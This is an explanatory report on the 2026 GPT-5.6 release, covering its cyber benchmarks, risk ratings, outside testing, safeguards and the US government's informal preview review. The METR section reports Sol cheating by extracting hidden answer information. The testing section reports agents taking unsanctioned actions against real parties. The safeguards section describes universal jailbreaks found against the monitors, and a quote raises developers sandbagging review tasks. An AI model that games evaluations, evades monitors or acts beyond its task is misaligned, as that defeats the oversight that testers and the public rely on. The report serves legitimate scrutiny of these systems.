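A model can earn credit for partial success. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report on the model, describes 16 possible achievements for each vulnerability, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses. The model gets five attempts, and an achievement counts if it appears in any of them. If a model reached six achievements in its first attempt and two different ones in its third, it would score 8 out of 16, or 50%. The final score is the average over all 41 vulnerabilities.

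A model can therefore get a respectable score without completing an attack. In the July tests by UK AISI and CAISI, the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 32% but never managed to run code of its choice. The most capable American models, which the two institutes did not name, did so for an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities.

OpenAI described Sol as "competitive with" Mythos Preview on this benchmark while using about a third of the output tokens. A model that needs less output can usually examine more vulnerabilities in the same time, which matters to both attackers and defenders.

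OpenAI also used ExploitGym, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, created with OpenAI and other AI companies. It has 869 challenges: 502 in ordinary programs, 181 in V8 and 186 in the Linux kernel. The model starts with an input that triggers a fault, and gets credit only if it produces a working exploit. Another AI model checks that the exploit used the intended fault and not a shortcut. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*, published in August, rated ExploitBench harder than ExploitGym because ExploitBench includes more defensive protections.

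Sol scored higher than OpenAI's other models on ExploitGym. Terra performed about as well as GPT-5.5, and Luna about as well as the older GPT-5.4. These results give little reason for holding back the two smaller models, since the public could already use models about as good at hacking.

### Chromium, Firefox and the "Critical" threshold

Finding a new flaw is harder than exploiting one already described. OpenAI tested Sol on the harder task with an internal evaluation called VulnLMP, in which the model searched widely used, well-defended software for unknown vulnerabilities and tried to exploit them. The targets included Firefox and Chromium, the open-source browser that Chrome is based on. Sol worked for days at a time and pursued many leads in parallel, with some supervision and redirection. Because programs crash for many harmless reasons, OpenAI treated a crash as only a lead until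 there was reproducible evidence of a security problem.

Sol found real bugs and built parts of exploits. In one case it gained some control over a program through a memory flaw that GPT-5.5 had only been able to use to crash the program. But Sol never produced a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI blamed this more on poor judgement than on a lack of searching, saying Sol had trouble deciding which leads deserved more work and turning crashes into something an attacker could control.

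OpenAI relied on this result to rate Sol below "Critical", the top level for hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws and build working exploits for them, "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention".
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of complete attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

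The level below, High, covers models that remove existing obstacles to large-scale hacking, for example by automatically finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities. OpenAI rated Sol, Terra and Luna as High, the first time it had given that rating to the smaller models in a family.

These levels are too broad to explain the government's request. GPT-5.5 was also rated High, and OpenAI released it without a government-approved customer list. The Critical standard is so demanding that a model that could break into one major browser without help, but not into "many" such systems, might not meet its first condition. OpenAI first designated a model as Critical with Astra, according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), published in September.

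The rating also reflects what the model can do alone more than what a skilled person can do with it. In August, OpenAI announced that its researchers had used GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version for security professionals, to find two previously unknown flaws in V8. Together, the flaws could let an attacker escape the protective barrier around web pages, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026). Google fixed the problem. The discovery is consistent with the earlier rating because people guided the work, but people would also guide many real attacks.

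### What outside testers found

UK AISI, the British government's testing institute, and Irregular, an AI security company, tested Sol's hacking ability. METR, a non-profit research organisation, measured its ability to complete long software tasks. The table gives their main results, along with earlier figures from UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May.

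| Tester | Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | 7 of 10 attempts | Mythos Preview: 6 of 10; GPT-5.5: 3 of 10 in May, 2 of 10 in OpenAI's July report |
| UK AISI | Solve expert-level hacking puzzles | 95% | GPT-5.5: 85% |
| Irregular | Find and exploit unknown flaws in current products | 19 of 197 challenges | GPT-5.5: 11 of 205 |
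| METR | Complete long software tasks | 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how cheating counts | None considered reliable |

The simulated network test is the best independent evidence for the "Mythos-like" claim. Sol completed the attack once more than Mythos Preview did, a negligible difference over ten attempts. Sol's lead over GPT-5.5, 7 completions to 2, is larger but still uncertain, because two equally able models would differ by at least that much by chance about 7% of the time.

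OpenAI's report also gives no result for Sol on "Cooling Tower", a second simulated attack that Mythos Preview completed in three of ten attempts in UK AISI's tests. The report describes a different network with added defences such as antivirus software, where Sol reached step 21 of 23 in three of ten attempts but never finished.

UK AISI concluded that Sol could attack at least small company networks with weak security, if it already had access and someone had directed it to attack. Real networks are larger and more complicated than the simulated one used in the test, and they may have staff watching for intruders. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

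Irregular was less impressed, judging Sol "on-par or slightly stronger" than GPT-5.5 at offensive hacking. Sol found serious new flaws, including one that let users with read-only access to a database change and delete its contents. But GPT-5.5 had also found the most severe flaws in Irregular's tests. Sol solved none of the nine hardest challenges, but nine is too few to rule out that it can solve some challenges that hard. If it could solve one in five, it would still fail all nine about 13% of the time.

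The only direct comparison between Sol and Mythos 5 is on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known vulnerabilities. Sol scored 83.6% and Mythos 5's published score is 83.8%, though the two scores may come from different set-ups. The updated GPT-5.5-Cyber had scored higher than both and had met little political resistance, but it went to vetted defenders, while OpenAI wanted to sell Sol to everyone.

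METR's work provides little information about hacking. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete half the time. Sol repeatedly cheated, for example by extracting hidden information about the expected answers. METR (2026) got 11.3 hours by counting cheating as failure and more than 270 hours by counting it as success. Leaving out the attempts with cheating gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* placed the lowest figure about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Mythos.

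METR's independence was also limited, because OpenAI had a legal right to review the post and block conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR said the review had not changed its conclusions. OpenAI published the UK AISI and Irregular results in its own safety report.

Sol was probably about as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, which was a reasonable cause for concern. But GPT-5.5 had already come close to Mythos Preview on some tests, so officials' tolerance had probably changed as well as the technology. The restriction on Anthropic's models came between the releases of GPT-5.5 and Sol.

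### How the safeguards work

OpenAI put several layers of protection around the models. It trained Sol to refuse requests such as attacking a bank's computers, even when the user disguises the purpose. If Sol starts to answer anyway, classifiers look for signs of danger in the model's internal activity and in the conversation. They can pause the answer while a separate reasoning model checks the exchange and either blocks the answer or lets it continue. OpenAI may also review the account for a pattern of suspicious requests, then restrict or ban it.

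The monitoring system caught 80.6% of the risky hacking examples in OpenAI's test set, compared with 94.8% of the risky biology examples. OpenAI chose difficult and borderline examples, so these figures do not measure how much misuse the system misses in ordinary use.

It may be tolerable for the safeguards to miss some requests, because a serious attack takes dozens or hundreds of steps. Suppose an attacker needs 100 requests and each has a 95% chance of getting past the safeguards. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that all 100 get through is about 0.6%. In practice an attacker can retry, but retrying takes time and each failure may draw attention to the account.

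A universal jailbreak defeats this protection because the same method works on many different requests. OpenAI's automated search for such jailbreaks used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip, or about 29 days on 1,000 chips. With blocking turned off, Sol could still solve 83.0% of the CyberGym tasks under the best jailbreak found, so the jailbreak barely weakened the model. The first version of the safeguards cut this to 10.0%, and further fixes cut it to zero, though the zero applies only to that jailbreak.

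In every round of testing, UK AISI's staff also found universal jailbreaks for hacking tasks, often within hours, and these appeared to leave the model's abilities intact. Unlike real attackers, the testers could see the safety monitor's reasoning and get live feedback from the classifiers. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each reported jailbreak before the general release, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

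This is hard to reconcile with the government's treatment of Anthropic. The Commerce Department had restricted Fable 5 after Amazon's researchers reported one bypass, and Anthropic said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. Four weeks later GPT-5.6 went on general sale, although a British government laboratory had found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing. American officials may not have given a foreign laboratory's results much weight, and they may also have trusted OpenAI more than Anthropic to deal with new problems. Either way, resistance to jailbreaks cannot have been the only test a model had to pass.

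### From the preview to the general release

CAISI continued testing GPT-5.6 after the limited preview began on 26 June. OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions, and they were still there on 7 July, according to Axios. That day a source told Axios that the administration had given the go-ahead for a broad launch, but the White House rejected that description. OpenAI announced late that night that all three models would launch on Thursday 9 July.

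On the day of the release, Altman told CNBC that OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with the administration. He did not detail the changes, but described a "collaborative back and forth" with officials including Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026). Quartz (2026) also named National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and reported that federal reviewers had raised concerns for OpenAI to resolve.

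Altman's account means that the Treasury had a part in the episode, at least through its secretary, but it does not show that the department tested the model. Axios reported that Altman also called the government's technical capabilities "impressive". He had a reason to be polite, since OpenAI would soon need the same officials' cooperation on other models.

The talks had begun before the preview, so OpenAI may have made some of the changes before 26 June.

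### What changed in the model and its safeguards

OpenAI published a safety report, the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), when the preview began, and another on the day of the general release. The differences between them give some idea of what Altman may have meant.

| Subject | 26 June | 9 July |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's and Irregular's hacking results for Sol | Included | Unchanged |
| Computing time spent searching for jailbreaks | Over 700,000 hours | Unchanged |
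| Risky hacking examples caught by the monitor | 81.6% | 80.6% |
| Claim that Sol's safeguards block about ten times more potentially harmful activity than before | Absent | Included |
| Option to retry a request on a less capable model | Absent | Included |
| UK AISI's tests of hacking ability and safeguards | Absent | Included |
| Further limits on "high-risk entities" and "high-risk jurisdictions" | Absent | Included |
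| OpenAI's judgement of the safeguards | Sufficient for the preview | Sufficient for general availability |

OpenAI probably did not retrain the model during the preview. METR reported on 26 June that it had already tested the "final checkpoint", meaning the finished version. The hacking results also stayed the same. Most of the changes were therefore probably to the safeguards or the rules on who could use the model.

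The claim about blocking ten times more activity is hard to interpret. OpenAI may have tightened the safeguards during the preview, and the new retry option suggests it expected them to interrupt more legitimate work. But the monitor's score on the test set fell slightly, so the figure may describe protections that were already in place on 26 June. "Potentially harmful" activity also includes requests from people with honest purposes, so the figure does not show that the safeguards stop ten times as many attacks.

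OpenAI may also have changed the role of the reasoning model that reviews conversations. In the preview report, OpenAI said the model checked material that a classifier had flagged. IT Brief UK, summarising the July announcement, reported that the model now reviewed conversations without relying only on those flags, which would help catch dangerous requests that the classifiers missed. However, OpenAI's July safety report still describes the two-stage system, so it is unclear how much changed.

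The new limits on high-risk organisations and places are the most likely sign of government influence. They match the administration's concerns about foreign access, which had already led officials to exclude some foreign entities from the preview. OpenAI also began requiring individual members of Trusted Access for Cyber to turn on stronger account security to keep using its most capable hacking models. This makes it harder to steal a trusted user's access. OpenAI did not say that the government had asked for either measure.

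OpenAI also narrowed one of its claims. In June it wrote that models were better at finding and fixing flaws than at "exploiting those vulnerabilities in real attacks". In July it revised the passage to say only that they were better at defensive work than at reliable, autonomous attacks on "hardened targets". The narrower claim fits UK AISI's finding that Sol could take over a weakly defended network, but OpenAI kept the broader wording in the report's opening summary.

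### What the extra time could establish

The preview lasted 13 days, but the reported go-ahead came on 7 July, 11 days after it began. Two weekends and the Independence Day holiday left about six ordinary working days in that period. CAISI may have started earlier, since OpenAI had shown officials what the model could do before the preview, but it is unclear whether CAISI's testers had used the model themselves by then.

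That was enough time to run existing benchmarks and check that particular fixes worked. Since UK AISI could often find a jailbreak within hours, testers and developers could find a problem, fix it and test again several times. Four private firms had been looking for jailbreaks since 3 June and continued during the preview. OpenAI wrote that it had dealt with everything those firms found before the launch.

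A preview of a couple of weeks could not show that the safeguards would hold up against the public. The roughly 20 customers were organisations that OpenAI trusted, so their use could reveal whether the safeguards got in the way of normal work, but it was a poor test of whether they would stop criminals. There is no public count of the flaws these customers found or fixed, so it is also unclear how much the delay helped defenders.

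After the release, UK AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet during a hacking test. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of these and Sol for two. UK AISI had turned off Sol's misuse classifiers for the test, and OpenAI pointed out that these conditions did not reflect ordinary use. The incident still showed that an agent may attack something its user never meant it to touch, a danger that benchmark scores can miss.

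CAISI published no results for GPT-5.6. Techopedia wrote that CAISI had verified the success rate of more than 99% for Fable 5's new filter, but there is no comparable figure for GPT-5.6. There is also no public list of the concerns that officials raised about GPT-5.6.

The timing suggests the tests may not have determined the release date. Before the preview began, Altman sent staff a memo telling them when to expect the general release, and it came at that time. CAISI may have found only problems that OpenAI could fix quickly, or officials and the company may already have had a date in mind.

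## Whether the approval was voluntary and whether the order authorised it

The order did not give anyone the power to approve OpenAI's customers or to decide when GPT-5.6 went on general sale. It did describe an arrangement much like the limited preview, and officials need no special authority to ask a company to agree to one. Whether OpenAI was free to refuse depends less on the order's text than on what the company had reason to expect if it said no.

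### The preview compared with section 3

Several steps in the episode have some counterpart in section 3 of the order, but only one comes close to matching.

| What happened | Nearest clause | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI showed officials the model's abilities before launch | 3(b)(i) and 3(b)(ii) | Partial: nobody announced that the model was covered |
| ONCD and OSTP asked for a small first group | None | Section 3(b) lists things a developer can choose to do |
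| OpenAI sent names and officials gave feedback | 3(b)(iii) | Close, if the model had been covered |
| Officials excluded some foreign entities | 3(b)(iii) | Doubtful: the clause has no criteria and no veto |
| CAISI tested the model during the preview | 3(b)(ii) | Poor: government access should come before the partner stage |
| Officials reportedly gave the go-ahead for general release | None | The order does not regulate general release |

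The exchange of names resembles the process in section 3(b)(iii), under which developers and the government choose trusted partners together, but that clause applies only to covered frontier models. The NSA's director could in theory have designated GPT-5.6 as one in secret, since the benchmark is classified. *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) points out that the order does not make a designation depend on a developer's request. However, there is no sign that the director designated GPT-5.6.

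The framework was also unfinished. The agencies had until 1 August to complete it, and OpenAI's executives told reporters on 26 June that the agencies had not yet done so. CAISI's testing did not depend on the framework, because OpenAI already had a testing agreement with CAISI.

Even a finished framework would have covered only part of what happened. If the agencies had completed it by 20 June and the NSA had designated GPT-5.6 as covered, OpenAI could have asked officials to help choose its first 20 customers, and their comments on its list would have fallen under 3(b)(iii). But OpenAI could still have opened the model to everyone on 27 June, a day after the partners got it, because no clause would have required it to wait until 9 July.

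### A request in the order's spirit

An executive order is a presidential instruction to the executive branch. It is not a statute, as LawAI stressed in a commentary on a different AI order, and the president generally needs authority from the Constitution or an act of Congress to impose duties on a private company. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* noted that the 2 June order invokes no particular statute, and argued that the administration could not lawfully have created a mandatory permitting system this way and that courts would have stopped any attempt.

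The order could still influence a request. It sets out a policy of working "collaboratively with the private sector" and introduces the idea of trusted partners who get a model early. An official could therefore have truthfully told OpenAI that starting with a small group was the kind of release the president wanted. But section 3(c) rules out any claim that section 3 required OpenAI to wait for approval.

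OpenAI's account fits the first kind of conversation. The company wrote that it was limiting the preview at the government's "request" and would help develop the order's framework in the meantime. No official in the published accounts cites section 3 as a legal basis for holding the model back.

Some commentators blurred this distinction. *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, a newsletter article, said that within weeks the government had used the order's "voluntary" system to shape the release of two powerful models. That system did not exist yet, and the Commerce Department had used export controls against Anthropic. The Decoder wrote more cautiously that the request to OpenAI "likely stems from" the order.

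Mowshowitz thought the White House would have made the request even without an order, which he saw as a symptom of officials' alarm about hacking. Good evidence supports this view. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the White House had already asked Anthropic not to give more organisations access to Mythos. Officials worried about who might get hold of the model and whether Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both the government and more customers. That request came before Trump signed the order. The order probably affected what officials asked of OpenAI more than whether they asked.

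### The White House denial

In a statement to Axios on 8 July, a White House official said, "No such permission is required or granted". The official said that the order bars mandatory licensing, that any testing or meetings with government experts are voluntary, and that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies".

The official was right that OpenAI did not legally need permission. The official overstated section 3(c), which only prevents officials from using section 3 as authority for licensing. But nobody has identified another law that required OpenAI to get approval for GPT-5.6.

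The claim that nobody granted permission is much harder to accept. Smillie reported on 9 July that OpenAI said it had received a green light from the US government's leadership. In June another official had told The Washington Post that the administration signed off on the customer list, and Altman told staff in a memo that the government was "approving access". People often give permission that the law does not require, as when neighbours are asked whether a party would bother them and say to go ahead, though the party was legal anyway.

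The claim about timing and scope also conflicts with Altman's post on the day of the preview. The post began "Bad news" and said GPT-5.6 was launching in limited preview at the government's request, "instead of the open access launch we were planning on". The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes the post, which is the clearest evidence that the request changed both when most customers got the model and who got it first. OpenAI had known a staged release was possible, but if Altman's account is right, it was not planning one.

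OpenAI made the final decision in the narrow sense that it chose to accept the request, but this does not justify the official's word "entirely". Both sides also had reasons to choose their words carefully. The administration had just promised not to create a licensing system, and Altman was explaining a delay to staff and customers who would not like it.

### The charge of informal licensing

Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, argued when Trump signed the order that its testing programme was a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". On 26 June, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he wrote that events had proved him right. He complained that nobody knew what a company had to do to get a licence. Even the administration did not seem to know what safeguards would make it comfortable with the general release of a model as capable as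 Mythos.

Ball was right that the government had influenced two major releases in two weeks, but he attributed too much of that influence to the order, because officials did not use its framework in either case. He was more accurate when he said, as Roytburg and Nolan reported, that the country had had an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos, "with no consistent rules or firm boundaries on state power or public transparency". This dates the change to April, before the order.

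Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Fortune that the government was "repurposing existing legal authorities into what is effectively a backdoor licensing regime". This describes Anthropic's case well, because the Commerce Department applied export rules to an online service. It fits OpenAI's case less well, because officials cited no legal authority for that request. At most, OpenAI knew that officials might use the same authority again.

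An ordinary licensing system has an application, published criteria, a decision, a penalty for operating without a licence and usually some form of appeal. The GPT-5.6 arrangement had decisions but few of the other features. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* noted that organisations could not apply to join the list, and Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* found that the order gives officials no authority to delay or block a release. The arrangement therefore lacked both the legal force of a licensing system and its protections. A company refused a licence can usually ask for reasons and challenge them, but here no licence was officially required, so a company had no refusal to challenge.

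It was also unclear whose agreement a developer needed. Mowshowitz's *Fable 6*, written in early July, described several potential veto points, starting with the Commerce Department and the Pentagon. A developer could satisfy one office and then find that another objected, as seems to have happened to OpenAI when Lutnick called Altman.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, worried that a government might abuse this discretion. In its hypothetical example, officials secretly accept the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and reject the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence of partisan choices in the GPT-5.6 preview, but they would have been hard for outsiders to detect because the list was secret.

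### How government contracts add pressure

Tillipman explains the companies' cooperation by their interest in government sales, an explanation that does not depend on licensing or export controls. The largest AI developers already sell to the federal government and want to sell more. The government is the biggest buyer and also writes the rules for its suppliers, so it can reward companies for joining a voluntary programme without requiring them to join.

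She says an agency can do this in two ways. It can make participation a minimum condition for winning a contract, or it can count participation as an advantage when it compares bids. Suppose an agency scores bids for a coding assistant out of 100 and awards 10 points to developers that put their models through the government's review. A company that declines can still bid, but to beat a rival that took part it has to score more than 10 points higher on everything else. Tillipman argues that advantages of this kind often turn into minimum conditions. The government's security authorisation programme for cloud services similarly began as guidance to agencies and became, in practice, a requirement for selling those services to them.

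OpenAI and other developers had seen Anthropic fall out with the government and become subject to a federal ban on its models and a "supply chain risk" label. A court had temporarily blocked both measures by late June, but only after they had taken effect. Within days of the 2 June order, a presidential memorandum also directed defence and intelligence agencies to end contracts, where lawful, with companies that showed a pattern of conduct at odds with its AI policies.

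Tillipman published her analysis on 23 June, before news of the request to OpenAI came out, and there is no report that officials mentioned OpenAI's contracts. Her argument makes it easier to understand why OpenAI agreed, but it doesn't show that the government used contracts to get that agreement.

### When a request becomes coercion

American law on informal government pressure, which lawyers call "jawboning", comes mostly from free speech cases. As AEI's *Will the First Amendment Affect the Midterms?* explains, officials may try to persuade a company to suppress speech, but they may not coerce it. Coercion typically involves threatening consequences if the company refuses.

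Bantam Books v. Sullivan (1963) concerned a Rhode Island commission that sent book distributors lists of publications it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission could not ban a book, and the state argued that distributors were free to ignore its advice. But the commission's notices mentioned possible prosecution, police officers made follow-up visits, and one distributor withdrew the titles. The Supreme Court ruled against the commission. Reason's *The Supreme Court Ruled Against 'Informal Censorship' 6 Decades Ago* (2026) explains that pressure from an agency with no power to enforce its wishes can still be unconstitutional if its suggestions amount to commands.

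The White House's statement that companies alone decide on their releases is similar to Rhode Island's defence in Bantam Books. After that case, a court would not accept the statement as a complete answer and would also look at what happened when officials made the request.

The Supreme Court returned to the subject in NRA v. Vullo (2024). A New York regulator had written to insurance companies to discourage them from doing business with the National Rifle Association, the gun-rights group. The Court held unanimously that the NRA's allegations, if true, would amount to a violation, so its lawsuit could continue. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* describes the ruling less precisely, as a finding that New York had acted improperly. Courts in such cases ask whether a reasonable person would have taken the official's words as a threat, and they commonly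 consider four factors, none of which is decisive by itself.

| Factor | Evidence in OpenAI's case |
|---|---|
| Wording and tone | ONCD and OSTP made a request; Lutnick reportedly gave Altman a warning |
| Official's power over the company | Lutnick's department could restrict exports; the two White House offices had little power of their own |
| How the company understood it | OpenAI called the preview voluntary, but also the best path to a wider release |
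| Mention of consequences | None reported |

The best point in the government's favour is that no threat has been reported. But Lutnick had used his export powers on OpenAI's main rival 12 days before he spoke to Altman, reportedly after a request to pause had failed, so he did not need to say what might happen if OpenAI refused. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* concluded that developers now needed the government's permission, and OpenAI could reasonably have concluded the same.

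Some lawyers would not treat the request as suspicious. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Unambiguous First Amendment Law of Government Jawboning* rejects the idea that government requests are inherently coercive, partly because no official can change the law alone. It also rejects a looser test from Blum v. Yaretsky (1982), under which "significant encouragement" from the government can make it responsible for a private decision. The essay argues that this test does not belong in speech cases because nobody's speech was at stake in Blum.

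The point about single officials is weaker here than in most cases because, although Lutnick could not change the law alone, he could impose a new licence requirement on one company with a letter, as he had just done with Anthropic. A court could reasonably find that OpenAI agreed under pressure. It would probably want to know exactly what Lutnick said, and the published accounts of his call differ.

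### Whether a court could have helped

To win a free speech case, OpenAI would have had to prove both that the government coerced it and that the government was suppressing speech. It is unsettled whether releasing an AI model counts as speech. The digital-rights group EFF argues that it does. In the 1990s the group challenged export controls on encryption software and helped establish that computer code is a form of speech.

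The comparison is imperfect because the encryption cases concerned people who wanted to publish their code. OpenAI planned only to sell access to GPT-5.6, not to publish its code or weights. A better argument might be that the model's answers are speech, or that users have a right to receive them. According to Harvard Law Review, when Legion Legaltech sued over the restriction on Anthropic's models, it made the related argument that the models and their answers are "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some economic sanctions.

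In *The Once and Future Fable 5*, Mowshowitz accepted that code is technically speech but noted that governments already regulate many things that are speech to a similar degree. He did not expect courts to put AI models beyond regulation. If they did, he thought the government would use measures the courts still allowed, such as stopping companies from training very capable models.

The government's motive would matter too. In both Bantam Books and Vullo, officials were trying to suppress particular books or an organisation's views. With GPT-5.6, their stated concern was hacking, and nobody has reported that they objected to anything the model might say about politics. Genevieve Lakier, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told Platformer that the problem arises when officials use a legal threat as a "cudgel" to suppress speech they have "no power to suppress directly". Asking for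 a delay first looks like a milder alternative if the Commerce Department could lawfully have restricted GPT-5.6, and more like a way around the law if it could not. Whether it could is unclear, since the Harvard Law Review essay found the legal basis for the Anthropic restriction "novel and uncertain".

If a court decided that the First Amendment applied, the customer list would be hard to defend. Courts have long required any system for licensing speech to have definite standards and quick judicial review, and the GPT-5.6 arrangement had neither.

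Administrative law offers even less recourse. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the main law on challenging federal agencies, courts generally review only final actions with legal consequences. A request that a company can legally ignore probably does not qualify. Even a formal export restriction is hard to challenge this way, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from such review. Section 5(c) of the order also prevents anyone from suing for a breach of the order.

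*Governing AI R&D* (2025) identified possible legal challenges to a formal approval system for AI models under the First Amendment, administrative law and the Fourteenth Amendment, which requires states to provide fair procedure and equal treatment. The Fifth Amendment imposes similar limits on the federal government. An informal request may appeal to officials partly because, unlike a statute, it gives challengers no text to attack and officials no procedure to follow.

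The likely plaintiffs also faced practical obstacles to suing. OpenAI needed the goodwill of the officials it would have been suing, and it got its general release in 13 days, sooner than most courts would have ruled. A customer left off the list would have struggled even to start a lawsuit, because it would have had to prove that officials, not OpenAI, had kept it out.

### The case for the government's request

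Defenders of the request can argue that OpenAI was free to refuse and, separately, that the government was right to ask. The first argument rests partly on OpenAI's own views. The company had praised the order, and Altman wrote that it "gets the balance right". According to Just Security, an OpenAI executive told Politico that the company would push for mandatory evaluations of advanced models because no single developer should make such decisions alone. OpenAI objected to officials choosing its customers, but it supported government testing and had reasons to help make it work.

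Just Security gave less flattering reasons for OpenAI to cooperate. Large developers may benefit from a system that depends on access to officials, because smaller competitors lack that access. Leading companies can also gain some of the government's authority by presenting themselves as responsible. On this view, OpenAI cooperated willingly, but not necessarily for the public's benefit. The GPT-5.6 preview offers only limited support for this view, since OpenAI lost two weeks of sales and publicly complained about the arrangement.

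The source who told Axios about the request denied that the administration had become stricter. The source said officials were treating all models this powerful the same way because they wanted to be sure companies had adequate safeguards. CNN's source, in a report carried by Hiru News, described a "strange moment" with no real federal rules.

The test results partly support this argument. Sol was probably about as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, and British testers kept finding ways past its safeguards. A 13-day delay is also a minor drawback if it prevents even one serious attack. However, nobody has published evidence that the delay prevented one, and officials never explained what they needed the time for.

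Some critics of the process accepted the case for government involvement. Transformer had written, about the earlier limits on Mythos, that government control of deployment was "not necessarily a bad thing". The Center for American Progress conceded that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It wanted Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict dangerous models, subject to mandatory disclosure and court review.

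A real danger could justify asking for a delay, but it wouldn't make OpenAI's agreement voluntary. People whom a firefighter rightly orders out of a burning building are still not free to stay. If the risk from GPT-5.6 was great enough to override OpenAI's choice, the government had a good argument for a law openly allowing it to do so. Officials had to accept that OpenAI might release the model anyway if its choice was real. The administration never had to say in June which position it held, because OpenAI agreed.

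### The split among Trump's allies

The request exposed a disagreement among people who had supported Trump's approach to AI. David Sacks had defended the order on the day Trump signed it, writing that it "expressly forbids" a new licensing regime and so would not become an "FDA for AI", according to *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026) on the conservative website NewsBusters. But after the request to OpenAI, he warned, "We deviate from that strategy at our peril." Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* quotes the post, in which he praised Trump's decision a year earlier to treat AI as a global race that America would win through innovation.

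Sacks had warned Trump in May that voluntary vetting could turn into licensing. The events of June supported that prediction but not his later assurance about the order, because a clause limited to section 3 could not stop officials from using other powers or making informal requests.

Sacks's argument about China depends on how close Chinese developers were to American ones. Axios cited two security evaluations in which Chinese systems had caught up with the best American models on cybersecurity, and it reported that use of Chinese open models had surged as customers tried to cut costs. If the evaluations were right, holding back an American model would do little to keep those abilities from attackers. But in British and American government tests in July, the Chinese model Kimi K3 was well behind the most capable American models, so a short delay was less risky than Sacks suggested, though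 repeated long delays would be a bigger problem.

Investors and executives were more concerned about unpredictability. Paul Kedrosky, a venture capitalist, called the new restrictions "hugely bearish" for AI companies and compared the government to a hall monitor who was also "diluting the punch". He expected investors to value developers less if officials could delay their best products. Aaron Levie, the chief executive of the cloud storage company Box, thought the change was one of the most important in AI in four years. He said that developers had kept overtaking one another with each new release, and that this competition had helped drive progress.

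Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, went further, saying "This is how you crash the U.S. AI market." A single 13-day delay was unlikely to do that, but the warning is more plausible if it refers to a lasting system in which developers cannot predict when they may sell a new model or to whom.

Several of these people wanted the government to stay involved but to set rules. Mark Pincus, who founded the games company Zynga and has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, supported clear regulation but said "it's hard to build when there's a moving target". Dan Shipper, the chief executive of Every, called government involvement "actually super important", as long as officials balanced safety with broad access. Some of Trump's political supporters wanted much more government involvement. Days before the cancelled signing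 in May, Steve Bannon and more than 60 allies had urged the president to make testing of advanced models mandatory, Frazier and Rozenshtein reported.

Clear rules can also be exploited. Siméon Campos, who founded an AI start-up, warned that developers might "game" any benchmark the government relied on. A company that knew the exact tasks could train its model to do badly on them and so avoid review. Tillipman's proposal would partly address this by publishing the standards and methods but keeping the test questions and classified threat information secret. CAISI would be in charge of the public part, and approved outside assessors would do some of the testing.

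Keeping such a system free of politics would be harder. In the week the Anthropic models returned, the Supreme Court ruled that the president can dismiss the heads of most regulatory agencies at will. Mowshowitz thought this made a non-political AI regulator much harder to create. Congress could still write criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal into law, but the officials applying them would answer to the president.

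## The framework of August 2026 and later reviews of models

When OpenAI accepted the limited preview in June, it said it would help the administration develop a repeatable process for later models. The White House finished the order's voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline but kept the text secret. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from people who attended briefings and from a lawsuit.

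### From the July talks to the briefing of 4 August

Officials were already negotiating general standards during the preview. *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) reported on 2 July, citing the Financial Times, that the standards would set benchmarks and timelines and clarify who could use new models in the United States and abroad. An announcement was supposedly possible within a week, but the work took all month. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. As late as 29 July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) said it was unclear how reviews would work, which models counted and whether the framework was truly voluntary.

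Meanwhile, officials kept handling models one at a time. According to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, CNBC reported in mid-July that two lists of early users would need explicit government approval, one for Anthropic's Project Glasswing and the other for Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for its cybersecurity model. An official responded that the administration did not "provide approvals for AI releases". That response does not rule out approving a list of early users, which officials can do without approving the release itself. Google said on 21 July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

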